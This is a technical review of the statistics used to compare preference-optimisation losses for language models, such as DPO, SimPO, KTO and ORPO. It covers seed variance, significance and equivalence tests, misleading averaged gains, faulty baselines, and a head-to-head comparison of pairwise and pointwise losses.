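| Runs per method | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 0.6 | If it is 2 | If it is 4.4 |
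|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

These figures concern training noise on a fixed set of prompts. A claim about other prompts must add the evaluation error.

Wu and colleagues report a lead of 1.2 points, which is two standard deviations. Five runs per method would detect a true difference of that size with 80% probability, but would detect a difference of one standard deviation only about 29% of the time. The comparisons that do reach significance will tend to be those in which chance enlarged the gap, so if researchers run small studies and publish mainly the successes, the literature will overstate the gains.

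Giving both methods the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. Wu and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.008 from a paired t-test, which compares the two methods seed by seed. The correlation between the methods' scores on the same seed is very roughly 0.6, estimated from their rounded figures. Treating the runs as independent would have given a p-value of about 0.013.

With so few runs, the t-test relies heavily on the noise being normally distributed. Afrin and Shihab also used a test that does not need this assumption. They compared two methods of choosing preference pairs for DPO, at random or by how much several judges disagreed. Choosing by disagreement scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 across three seeds, according to a judge not used in training. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Two of the eight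 possible sign patterns give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25.

With three paired seeds, the lowest possible p-value on this test is 0.25. With five it is 0.063, and at least six seeds are needed to get below 0.05. Wu and colleagues' p-value of 0.008 therefore depends on the normality assumption, which a single failed run like the one in the Greek experiment would violate.

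### Testing many variants at once

A significance test at the 5% level has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when two methods are equally good. If researchers run 20 independent tests of variants that are only as good as the baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Comparisons with DPO are not independent when they all use the same DPO runs. If those runs are unusually poor, many variants will appear to beat DPO, and the number that do will be weak evidence that any of them is better.

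The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 variants, each must reach a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but tends to miss fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With either correction, researchers need more runs to detect the same difference. With five runs per method, a threshold of 0.0025 raises the detectable difference from 2.0 to about 3.4 standard deviations. Ten runs bring it back to about 2.0. If all the methods are about equally noisy, researchers can also estimate the standard deviation from all 21 methods together, and five runs are then enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations.

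The same problem arises when researchers compare one variant with DPO on many benchmarks and highlight the best result. They can avoid the correction by naming one main outcome before seeing any scores. Wu and colleagues treat the average over eight tests as their main evidence and the results on AIME24 and AMC23 as suggestive, which is sensible given how much those two scores varied.

### Resampling runs and prompts together

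Researchers can extend the bootstrap to get an interval that includes both kinds of noise by resampling both runs and prompts. For each method, they draw as many runs as it has, at random with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw a list of prompts in the same way, use that list for all the chosen runs of both methods, and compute the difference between the methods. They repeat this some 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Using the same list for every run preserves the correlation between the methods. If the methods shared seeds, researchers should also draw runs with the same seed as a pair.

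A common mistake is to pool the answers from all runs and treat each one as independent. Three models answering 805 prompts give 2,415 verdicts but only three examples of what the training recipe produces, so the pooled result applies only to those particular models. Afrin and Shihab make the same distinction, calling prompts repeated measurements within one trained model. Their pooled test gave a p-value of 0.41, higher than the 0.25 from their seed-level test, so pooling does not always make a gain look more significant.

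Resampling also cannot make up for having too few runs. Afrin and Shihab's three leads were all positive, so every resampled average is positive too. The 95% bootstrap interval over their seeds would be 0.002 to 0.035, which excludes zero and looks like a clear gain. Their t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from three runs, is −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero.

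### Claiming that two methods are the same

Finding no significant difference between methods does not show that they are equal. Studies that conclude that new variants do no better than DPO are open to this problem, because too few runs would produce the same finding even if some variants were better. Afrin and Shihab point out that to claim equality, researchers need to choose in advance a margin below which a difference would not matter in practice. The whole confidence interval must then lie inside that margin. Their own interval would fit only if a difference of 0.069, three times the average lead they observed, counted as negligible.

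The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One must reject the hypothesis that the new method is worse by the margin $m$ or more, and the other that it is better by $m$ or more. At the 5% level this is equivalent to asking whether a 90% interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. If the methods really are equal, the number of runs per method needed to show it 80% of the time is roughly

$$R = 17\left(\frac{\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

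Showing that two methods are within one point of each other takes about seven runs per method when the standard deviation is 0.6 points, and nearly 70 when it is 2 points. Detecting a one-point difference takes about as many. A study with three or five runs can usually rule out only large differences.

### Can researchers afford repeated training?

Repeating training is affordable for small models, although cost is the usual objection. Wu and colleagues report that their preference training takes several hours on eight A800 processors. If a run takes four hours and a processor costs two dollars an hour (both assumed figures), one run costs 64 dollars, and five runs each of two methods cost 640 dollars. At Arena-Hard's quoted price of 20 dollars per evaluation, judging all ten models adds 200 dollars.

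Tuning in many papers already takes far more training runs than repeating the final ones would. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each of four algorithms, 900 in total. For chat, they used two base models and two datasets and chose 16 models, one for each algorithm with each pairing of base model and dataset. Training each of these five more times would have taken 80 runs, about 9% of the 900 they had already done.

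Researchers can also combine tuning with repetition by trying each setting once, picking the best, and retraining only that one with new seeds. If they leave the original run out of the average, the reported score is not inflated by the luck that helped that run score best.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for large models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their two main effects with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per recipe for the 6.3-point effect and about 40 for the 3.2-point effect. They could afford neither, but repeating one recipe three times was enough to show that their single-run comparisons were unreliable. Researchers who can pay for only a few extra runs could therefore spend them on the DPO baseline, to learn roughly how much a score varies when the same recipe is retrained.

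Runs on different models or datasets can partly substitute for repeated runs. SAGE led NCA on all four models that Wu and colleagues trained, by 1.0 to 2.4 points, and each comparison used new training runs. Chance alone would produce four leads out of four one time in 16, as with ConfPO's four leads over SimPO. Results from four models are better evidence that a method helps in general than four runs of one model, but they do not show how much of the variation comes from the seed.

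Kirouane and Petrocheilos supported one of their findings by comparing 15 models they had trained over the course of the project. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, and the nine that went through a second phase with ordinary instructions averaged 66.7%. A test that reshuffles the 15 scores between the groups gave a p-value of 0.0008. However, the models also differed in the version of the training data. When the researchers reshuffled scores only among models trained on the same version, there were just 16 possible arrangements, and the p-value rose to 0.125.

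## What do averaged percentage gains show and hide?

Papers that report many scores often reduce them to one figure, the average gain over DPO. Even if every score were free of noise, that figure would depend on how the researchers combined the scores and on how low DPO's scores were. The comparison of SimPO with DPO that Meng and colleagues ran on Mistral-Base makes a good example:

| Score | DPO | SimPO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
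|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 42% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 66% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 16.6 | 6.2 | 60% |
| MT-Bench (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 2% |

The mean of the four percentages is 43%, which happens to be close to the length-controlled gain but is far from the other three. Two of the four come from AlpacaEval 2, which scores the same set of answers in two ways. A paper could defend averaging all four, but it could also defend either of two alternatives. Using only the length-controlled score from AlpacaEval 2 lowers the mean to 35%. Keeping both scores and leaving out MT-Bench, which barely separates methods, raises it to 56%.

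### Six ways to combine four scores

Researchers can also combine the scores in other ways. The last column of this table shows what happens if MT-Bench ratings are multiplied by ten, so that they are out of 100 like the win rates:

| Way of combining | SimPO's gain over DPO | With MT-Bench out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the differences | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Mean of the relative gains | 43% | 43% |
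| Ratio of the mean scores | 48% | 23% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 40% | 40% |
| Average rank among nine methods | 1.0 against DPO's 2.6 | 1.0 against DPO's 2.6 |
| Largest gain ("up to") | 8.3 points, or 66% | 8.3 points, or 66% |

The ratio of the mean scores halves because tests with large scores dominate the means. Both this ratio and the mean difference make sense only when all the scores use the same unit, but here the mean difference adds percentage points to rating points.

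The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that DPO scores 5% and 50% on two tests, method A scores 10% and 50%, and method B scores 5% and 60%:

| Method | Mean gain in points | Mean relative gain | Ratio of means | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| B | 5.0 | 10% | 18% | 10% |

B gained twice as many points as A, but A's mean relative gain is five times B's. They tie on average rank because each beats the other on one test.

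The mean of relative gains has a stranger defect. If one method scores 10% and 20% on two tests and another scores 20% and 10%, each is on average 25% better than the other (one score doubles and the other halves). The geometric mean avoids this. It multiplies the $K$ ratios of new score to old and takes the $K$th root:

$$G = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k}{b_k}\right)^{1/K}$$

In the example, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so $G$ is 1 and neither method leads. But the geometric mean still gives more weight to gains from a low base, as it does for method A, and a single score of zero makes it useless.

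Ranks don't require a common unit, so they are safer for combining win rates with ratings, but they discard the size of a lead. SimPO's 0.1-point lead on MT-Bench counts as much as its 6.2-point lead on Arena-Hard, and the two methods tie on MT-Bench when GPT-4 is the judge.

An "up to" figure is the largest measured gain, not the average, and it tends to grow with the number of comparisons. If a method's true gain were 5 points in each of 12 independent comparisons, and the noise in each had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest measured gain would typically be about 7.4 points.

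### Large percentages from low baselines

In the introduction to the HyPO paper, Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. Their results table has 12 pairs of win rates, three for each of four starting models, and the plain mean of the 12 relative gains matches that figure. Eight of the 12 come from AlpacaEval 2. The mean gain is 8.9 percentage points, and HyPO's mean win rate is 34% higher than DPO's.

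| Set-up | DPO's mean score | HyPO's mean gain in points | HyPO's mean relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 16.3 | 9.1 | 60% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 27.3 | 10.0 | 42% |
| Llama-3-Base | 23.1 | 10.9 | 47% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 37.9 | 5.7 | 15% |

Mistral-Base has the largest relative gain but only the third-largest gain in points. The largest of the 12 relative gains is 76% on Arena-Hard, where DPO had scored only 7.9%, but the rise of 6.0 points is below average.

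Continuous-utility DPO (CU-DPO) shows the effect even more clearly. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, score reasoning on a continuous scale instead of labelling it only as better or worse. They train seven models to choose a problem-solving strategy and then to carry it out well. The abstract promises gains of up to 6.6 points on mathematics tests drawn from the same sources as the training problems. The 21 gains in the results table average 6.0 points and all lie between 5.3 and 6.6, so "up to" exaggerates little here. (The uniformity is surprising for test sets of 150 problems, on which one problem is worth 0.7 points.)

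Mistral 7B rose from 3.8% to 9.2% on one test, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 64.2% to 69.8% on another. These gains are nearly equal in percentage points (5.4 and 5.6), but the relative gains are 142% for Mistral and 9% for DeepSeek-R1. Measured by the reduction in failures, DeepSeek-R1 improved more, with 16% fewer failures compared with 6% fewer for Mistral.

The next table gives the same three averages for each paper. It also includes SimPO's lead over DPO as measured originally and in Yuan and colleagues' rerun, each based on 12 win rates.

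| Comparison | Mean gain in points | Smallest and largest gain | Mean relative gain | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO over DPO (Yuan and colleagues) | 8.9 | 3.7 to 16.5 | 41% | 34% |
| CU-DPO over the starting models (Mohsin and colleagues) | 6.0 | 5.3 to 6.6 | 44% | 25% |
| SimPO over DPO (Meng and colleagues) | 5.4 | 1.2 to 9.9 | 31% | 24% |
| SimPO over DPO (Yuan and colleagues) | 4.8 | 0.6 to 8.6 | 22% | 18% |

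CU-DPO has a higher mean relative gain than HyPO, although its absolute gain is about 3 points smaller. Its baseline is also easier to beat, because it is the model before any preference training. In four comparisons with ordinary DPO, on coding and causal reasoning, CU-DPO led by 3.0 to 3.9 points. On mathematics tests from different sources than the training problems, its mean gain over the starting models was 1.9 points, and 6 of the 21 scores fell.

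The two SimPO rows differ mainly because the rerun had a stronger DPO baseline, with a mean win rate of 26.2% instead of 22.2%. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank by about a ninth when measured in percentage points, but by almost a third in relative terms.

Re-evaluating the same model can lower a baseline in the same way. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MixDPO, which trains on clear-cut pairs with DPO and on close ones with SFT. Its baselines are models that Meng and colleagues released, which it evaluates again. It reports a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% for DPO on Llama-3-Base, where the SimPO paper reports 18.2%. A five-point gain would be a relative improvement of 53% over the newer figure and 27% over the older one. This difference affects how to read the MixDPO abstract, which singles out length-controlled win rate for particularly strong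 gains.

Stated averages can also be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues compare CU-DPO with Step-DPO, which applies preferences to single reasoning steps. Their summary column lists average gains of 2.4 points for Step-DPO, 5.0 for CU-DPO and 7.1 for the two combined, but the scores in the same rows give averages of 2.1, 6.0 and 8.2. The errors understate CU-DPO's gains, so they do not appear intended to favour it.

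### When one test decides the average

Averages of accuracy scores avoid the problem of mixed units, but one test can still dominate them. Meng and colleagues also ran their models on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Mistral-Base, KTO averaged 63.4% and SimPO 59.3%:

| Test | KTO | SimPO | KTO's lead | Contribution to the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.9 | 59.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
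| ARC (school science) | 62.4 | 62.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 84.9 | 83.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.6 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Winograd (resolving pronouns) | 77.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.5 | 22.2 | 16.3 | 2.7 |

GSM8K accounts for almost two-thirds of KTO's 4.2-point lead over SimPO, and without it the lead would be 1.7 points. KTO also has the higher average in the other three set-ups, by 0.3, 0.2 and 1.1 points. Without GSM8K, SimPO would lead by 0.4 points on Mistral-Instruct and 1.2 on Llama-3-Base, and the two would tie on Llama-3-Instruct.

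In an unweighted mean, tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. On Mistral-Base, the nine methods' scores span 37 points on GSM8K and only 2 on Winograd, so Winograd can hardly affect the ranking. Researchers could divide each test's scores by their spread before averaging, which would give Winograd as much influence as GSM8K but would also magnify differences on Winograd that may be noise.

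Researchers should not simply drop GSM8K as an outlier, because a developer who needs a model for mathematics should care more about a 16-point gap there than about the average. Still, the gap may not come entirely from the loss functions. Meng and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation may have lowered GSM8K scores because of the training data, the hyperparameters or a mismatched chat template in the evaluation.

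An average can also hide opposite changes that offset each other. On Mistral-Base, the SimPO model scored 10.3 points higher on TruthfulQA and 5.9 points lower on GSM8K than the SFT model it started from, and its average was 1.9 points higher.

### When a failed baseline supplies the gain

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a side effect of DPO, in which lowering the probability of the worse response also lowers that of the better one. Its remedy, reward calibration, rescales the gradients of the two responses during training and works with many losses. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six tests by 12.18 points, from 24.26% to 36.44%, and SimPO's by 0.01 points.

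| Test | DPO | DPO with calibration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 11.66 | 30.31 | +18.65 |
| BBH | 29.12 | 44.83 | +15.71 |
| MuSR | 41.53 | 41.67 | +0.14 |
| ARC | 22.70 | 60.92 | +38.22 |
| MATH | 2.93 | 2.70 | −0.23 |
| GSM8K | 37.60 | 38.21 | +0.61 |

Three tests account for more than 99% of the calibrated model's 12-point average gain over plain DPO. On two of them, MMLU-Pro and ARC, plain DPO scored about as well as random guessing would, given that most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and ARC questions usually have four. The starting model averaged 36.13% before any preference training, only 0.3 points below the calibrated model. Almost all of the 12-point gain therefore recovers what the model lost under plain DPO.

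Some details suggest that the drop in scores was not a normal result of DPO. The plain DPO model and a model trained with another loss function, DDRO, have identical scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC, to two decimal places. This could happen if both models had broken down and gave the same default answer to every question. The DDRO model's zero scores on MATH and GSM8K fit this explanation, but the DPO model solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, as many as the working models, which is hard to reconcile with a breakdown.

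A longer run supports the same conclusion. After two passes over the data instead of one, plain DPO averaged 36.84%, and calibration added only 0.09 points. Chen and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate, so the first half of the longer run should have resembled the shorter one. A fault in the one-pass run or its evaluation seems more likely than a model falling from 30% to 12% on MMLU-Pro in the first pass and climbing back to 30% in the second.

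Averaging over losses would make the problem worse. Across the seven losses tested on Mistral, calibration gives a mean gain of 4.6 points but a median of 0.15, and the mean falls to 0.1 without DPO and DDRO. Chen and colleagues list the change for every loss rather than emphasising the mean, and they describe calibration on Mistral as mainly a way to stabilise weak runs, which is fair if the failures were real. Their results on the smaller Pythia 2.8B are better evidence for the method, because no baseline had collapsed and eight of nine losses improved, with a median gain of 1.3 points.

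Readers can often spot a faulty baseline by comparing its score with that of the model it started from. A DPO run that ends 12 points below its starting model needs repair or retraining before it serves as a baseline.

### How uncertain is an average?

An interval on an average must first settle what could have turned out differently. If the tests are fixed and only the questions might have been others, the errors of the single scores combine. For $K$ tests with independent errors, the standard error of the mean is

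$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{SE}_k^2}$$

For calibrated DPO on Mistral, the published errors imply an error of 0.7 points in the average score. Most of that comes from BBH, whose error is 3.01 in the main results table. Another table in the same paper gives a BBH error of 0.61 for the starting model, which has almost the same BBH score. Using that value lowers the error of the average to 0.5. Comparing the models question by question would make the error of the difference between them smaller than these figures suggest, but gains of 0.01 or 0.15 points in the average are still weak evidence of any improvement.

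The baseline's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a relative gain, so its error affects both. On Mistral-Base, the standard errors of SimPO's and DPO's raw win rates were 1.2 and 1.0 points. If the errors are independent, the relative gain of 66% has a standard error of about 16 points and a 95% interval from roughly 34% to 98%. The gain is clearly above zero, but reporting only the 66% figure implies far more precision than the data support.

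Researchers can compute an interval for an average across benchmarks with the bootstrap described earlier, by resampling the prompts within each benchmark and recalculating the average. They need to use the same resampled prompts for both AlpacaEval 2 scores so that the interval reflects the correlation between them.

A claim about tests that nobody has run yet needs a wider interval, based on how much the gain varies from test to test. KTO's six leads over SimPO have a mean of 4.2 points and a standard deviation of 6.4, which gives a 95% t-interval of −2.5 to 10.8. KTO's lead on these tests can be real and still be weak evidence that it would lead on a seventh. The interval also assumes that the six tests are a random sample of all the tests that matter and that the leads are roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is doubtful because one lead is 16 points and the others are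 much smaller.

Rank tests avoid the normality assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. KTO and SimPO tie on Winograd, which leaves five differences. Only the smallest favours SimPO, and the p-value is 0.125. Even if all five favoured KTO, the result would not reach the 5% level, as with five training seeds.

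To compare more than two methods, researchers can rank all of them on each test and average the ranks. The Friedman test then asks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. For the nine methods on Mistral-Base it gives a p-value of about 0.002. KTO has the best average rank, 2.1, followed by ORPO with 2.7 and SimPO with 4.3, so KTO's place at the top does not depend on the size of its GSM8K score. A follow-up test, the Nemenyi test, sets the gap that any two methods must exceed. For $k$ methods and $N$ tests the gap is

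$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ is 3.10 for nine methods at the 5% level. With six tests the gap is 4.9 ranks. Only the leads of KTO and ORPO over RRHF, which came last on five of the six tests, are that large. The Friedman result therefore establishes that the nine methods are not all equal, but it does not separate KTO from SimPO or DPO.

All these rank tests assume that each benchmark is a separate piece of evidence, which is rarely true in this literature. If $K$ equally noisy gains each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

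$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big)$$

If 12 scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their mean is no more precise than the mean of two independent scores. SimPO beat DPO on all 12 win rates in the original experiments. If the methods were equally good and the 12 results independent, the probability that one method would win all 12 is 0.0005. But AlpacaEval 2's raw and length-controlled win rates come from the same answers. Counting them as one result per set-up leaves eight results and a probability of 0.008. The scores within a set-up also come from the same pair of trained models, so one lucky training run can raise all of them. Counting each set-up once leaves four wins out of four and a probability of 0.125.

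## Do newer losses beat DPO when all are tuned in one setup?

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that promote their own method. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead trained eight losses in one pipeline, tuning beta and the learning rate for each, to find out which features of a loss matter. On their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the seven newer losses scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and four scored clearly lower.

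### Eight losses in one pipeline

The chat experiments started from the base models Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each went through one pass of SFT on UltraChat and one pass of preference optimisation on UltraFeedback. For every loss, the researchers tried at least six values of beta, usually with four learning rates each.

They divide the losses into two families. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each response:

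$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = \phi(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{point}} = \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the better and worse responses, which in DPO are the changes in log-probability. For the sky pair the changes were +2 and −3, and DPO's loss at a beta of 0.1 was 0.47. If the changes were −2 and −7, DPO's loss would still be 0.47, because the gap is the same. A simple pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$, would rise from 1.15 to 1.20, because it also penalises the drop in the better response's probability.

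DPO, IPO, SimPO and a modified ORPO are pairwise losses, while NCA, APO-Zero, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) and Cal-DPO are pointwise. Cal-DPO combines both types, because it keeps a DPO-style term and adds squared penalties that pull each response's score towards a target. Treating it as pointwise is reasonable because, at its best beta on the 8B model (0.0003), the penalties' gradients are several thousand times larger than the DPO-style term's at the start of training.

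The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates, and the brackets give 95% intervals:

| Loss | Family | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | MT-Bench, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) | 4.14 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 5.22 |
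| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 5.31 |
| ORPO, modified | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 5.14 |
| ASFT, modified | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 4.96 |

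The standard errors of the AlpacaEval 2 scores are about 0.8 points for the 8B models and 0.5 points for the 3B models. The Arena-Hard intervals are again about half as wide as those the binomial formula gives for 500 prompts.

DPO has the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the pairwise losses at 8B, but it trails the leader, ORPO, by only 1.4 points. SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.8 and 7.5 in the most similar set-up in the SimPO paper, Llama-3-Base. DPO's beta probably explains part of why SimPO's lead is smaller here. The best beta was 0.003, while the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01, and DPO scored 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2 compared with their 18.2%. The starting model was also newer, so tuning may not account for the whole difference.

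DPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on the 3B model. A second 3B experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, was too easy to separate the methods. Seven loss functions had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% over 500 comparisons, and ASFT had a win rate of 87.2%. DPO's win rate of 91.2% has a standard error of 1.3 points.

Larger differences remain on Mistral 7B. SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors by the binomial formula, even without pairing the results by prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO had the higher raw win rate (23.3% to 21.8%), but IPO led after length control (24.5% to 23.1%). Length control raised IPO's score by 2.7 points and lowered SimPO's by 0.2, which suggests that SimPO wrote longer answers and that its Arena-Hard lead may partly reflect length.

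The published standard errors of those two length-controlled scores, 0.06 and 0.10 points, seem implausibly small. They would make IPO's 1.5-point lead more than 12 standard errors, although the raw win rates from the same answers have standard errors of 1.3 points. The length-controlled standard errors are about ten times as large for Llama 8B.

### A separate SFT stage and an added beta

The ORPO and ASFT in the table are not the published methods. Like ORPO, ASFT originally merged SFT into its loss and had no beta. ASFT's preference term treats each response as a separate yes-or-no question:

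$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT, preference}} = -\log p(y_w) - \log\big(1 - p(y_l)\big)$$

where $p(y)$ is again the exponential of the average log-probability. Both responses in the sky pair have $p$ = 0.33, so the loss is 1.10 + 0.41, or about 1.5. ORPO uses the same odds but compares them, which gives 0.69 for the tie. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that ORPO's preference term is never larger than ASFT's. They suggest that this helps explain ASFT's lower scores, though a bound on the loss does not determine which model writes better answers.

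Their first change was to run SFT as a separate stage and then train on the preference term alone. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, starting from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT, then the full original loss | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

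DPO scored 23.4% from the same SFT model. Dropping the SFT term therefore brought ORPO level with DPO on this benchmark, though it still trailed on Arena-Hard, with 15.3% against DPO's 17.5%. The original one-stage methods received more tuning, with 24 combinations of learning rate, weight and number of passes, compared with three learning rates for the separated form. However, their best weight $\lambda$ was 1, the largest value tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap between the one-stage and separated forms.

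The other change was to multiply the log-odds by beta:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(o_w - o_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma(\beta o_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$$

with $o_w$ and $o_l$ for the log-odds of the two responses. Setting beta to 1 recovers the preference terms of the original losses. On Llama 8B, with SFT on UltraChat, the best betas were 0.5 for ORPO and 0.1 for ASFT. Tuning beta raised their AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3.46 and 8.27 points. On the summarisation task the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points.

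Some of ORPO's 3.46-point gain may be luck, because the tuned score is the best of 24 runs and the score at beta 1 is the best of four. With noise of one point per run, the larger search would add about 0.9 points on average, leaving most of the gain. ASFT's gain is far too large for luck of this kind to explain.

The near-tie between ORPO and DPO therefore does not apply to ORPO as published, which has no separate SFT stage. In the UltraFeedback experiment, that one-stage version finished 8.6 points behind DPO. A developer who adopts ORPO to avoid a separate SFT stage would give up most of the improvement found here. The SFT stage can be small, though, since all eight losses reached at least 95% of their full performance when SFT used about 10% of UltraChat, or 21,000 examples.

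### Pairwise losses against pointwise ones

At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Pairwise losses lead by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. A different judge, Kimi K2.5, rated the MT-Bench answers, so a bias specific to GPT-4 is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Gorbatovski and colleagues check it with a permutation test. Suppose that the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" have nothing to do with performance. Any four of the eight losses could then equally well have carried the first label, and there are

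$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 70$$

ways to choose them. The p-value is the share of these groupings in which the chosen four lead the others by at least as much as the real pairwise group does. When the four pairwise losses hold the top four places, only the real grouping qualifies, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. The test cannot give a smaller value, however large the gap.

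The 3B scores on AlpacaEval 2 are less extreme. The pairwise scores total 43.90, and three other groupings have a higher total, including the one that replaces SimPO with ASFT, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. On MT-Bench at 3B the p-value is 0.443, but on Arena-Hard and on raw win rate it is again 0.014.

The test is one-sided, which assumes the researchers expected pairwise losses to do better. A two-sided test would double the smallest p-value to 0.029. The four p-values of 0.014 at 8B also come from the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations. More fundamentally, the test treats the eight losses as separate examples, although several are closely related.

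Experiments in mathematics provide additional evidence without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six tests:

| Loss | Family | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 22.16 | 23.99 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 30.17 | 32.78 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 29.96 | 32.27 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 28.92 | 31.48 |
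| ORPO, modified | Pairwise | 29.66 | 32.77 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28.37 | 30.81 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 28.61 | 30.79 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 29.36 | 30.97 |
| ASFT, modified | Pointwise | 29.03 | 30.78 |

DPO has the highest average at both sizes, though it leads ORPO by only 0.01 points at 14B. The pairwise losses again take the top four places at 14B. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the two families comparable at 7B, but applying their permutation test to the 7B averages gives a p-value of 3/70, or 0.043. The gap at 7B is smaller, 0.8 points instead of 1.5, but it is still some evidence that the pairwise losses do better.

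A cleaner test keeps the score the same and changes only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT form one such pair because both use the odds. The researchers built two more from scores in other papers, AlphaPO's and the "forward KL" version of f-DPO. These are the pairwise version's leads in points:

| Score | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
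| Odds (ORPO against ASFT) | 7.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| AlphaPO | – | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The pairwise version does better in all seven comparisons, but the two smallest differences are within the noise. For pointwise AlphaPO at 14B, the selected values of both settings were the lowest in the search, so a wider search might have reduced the gap there.

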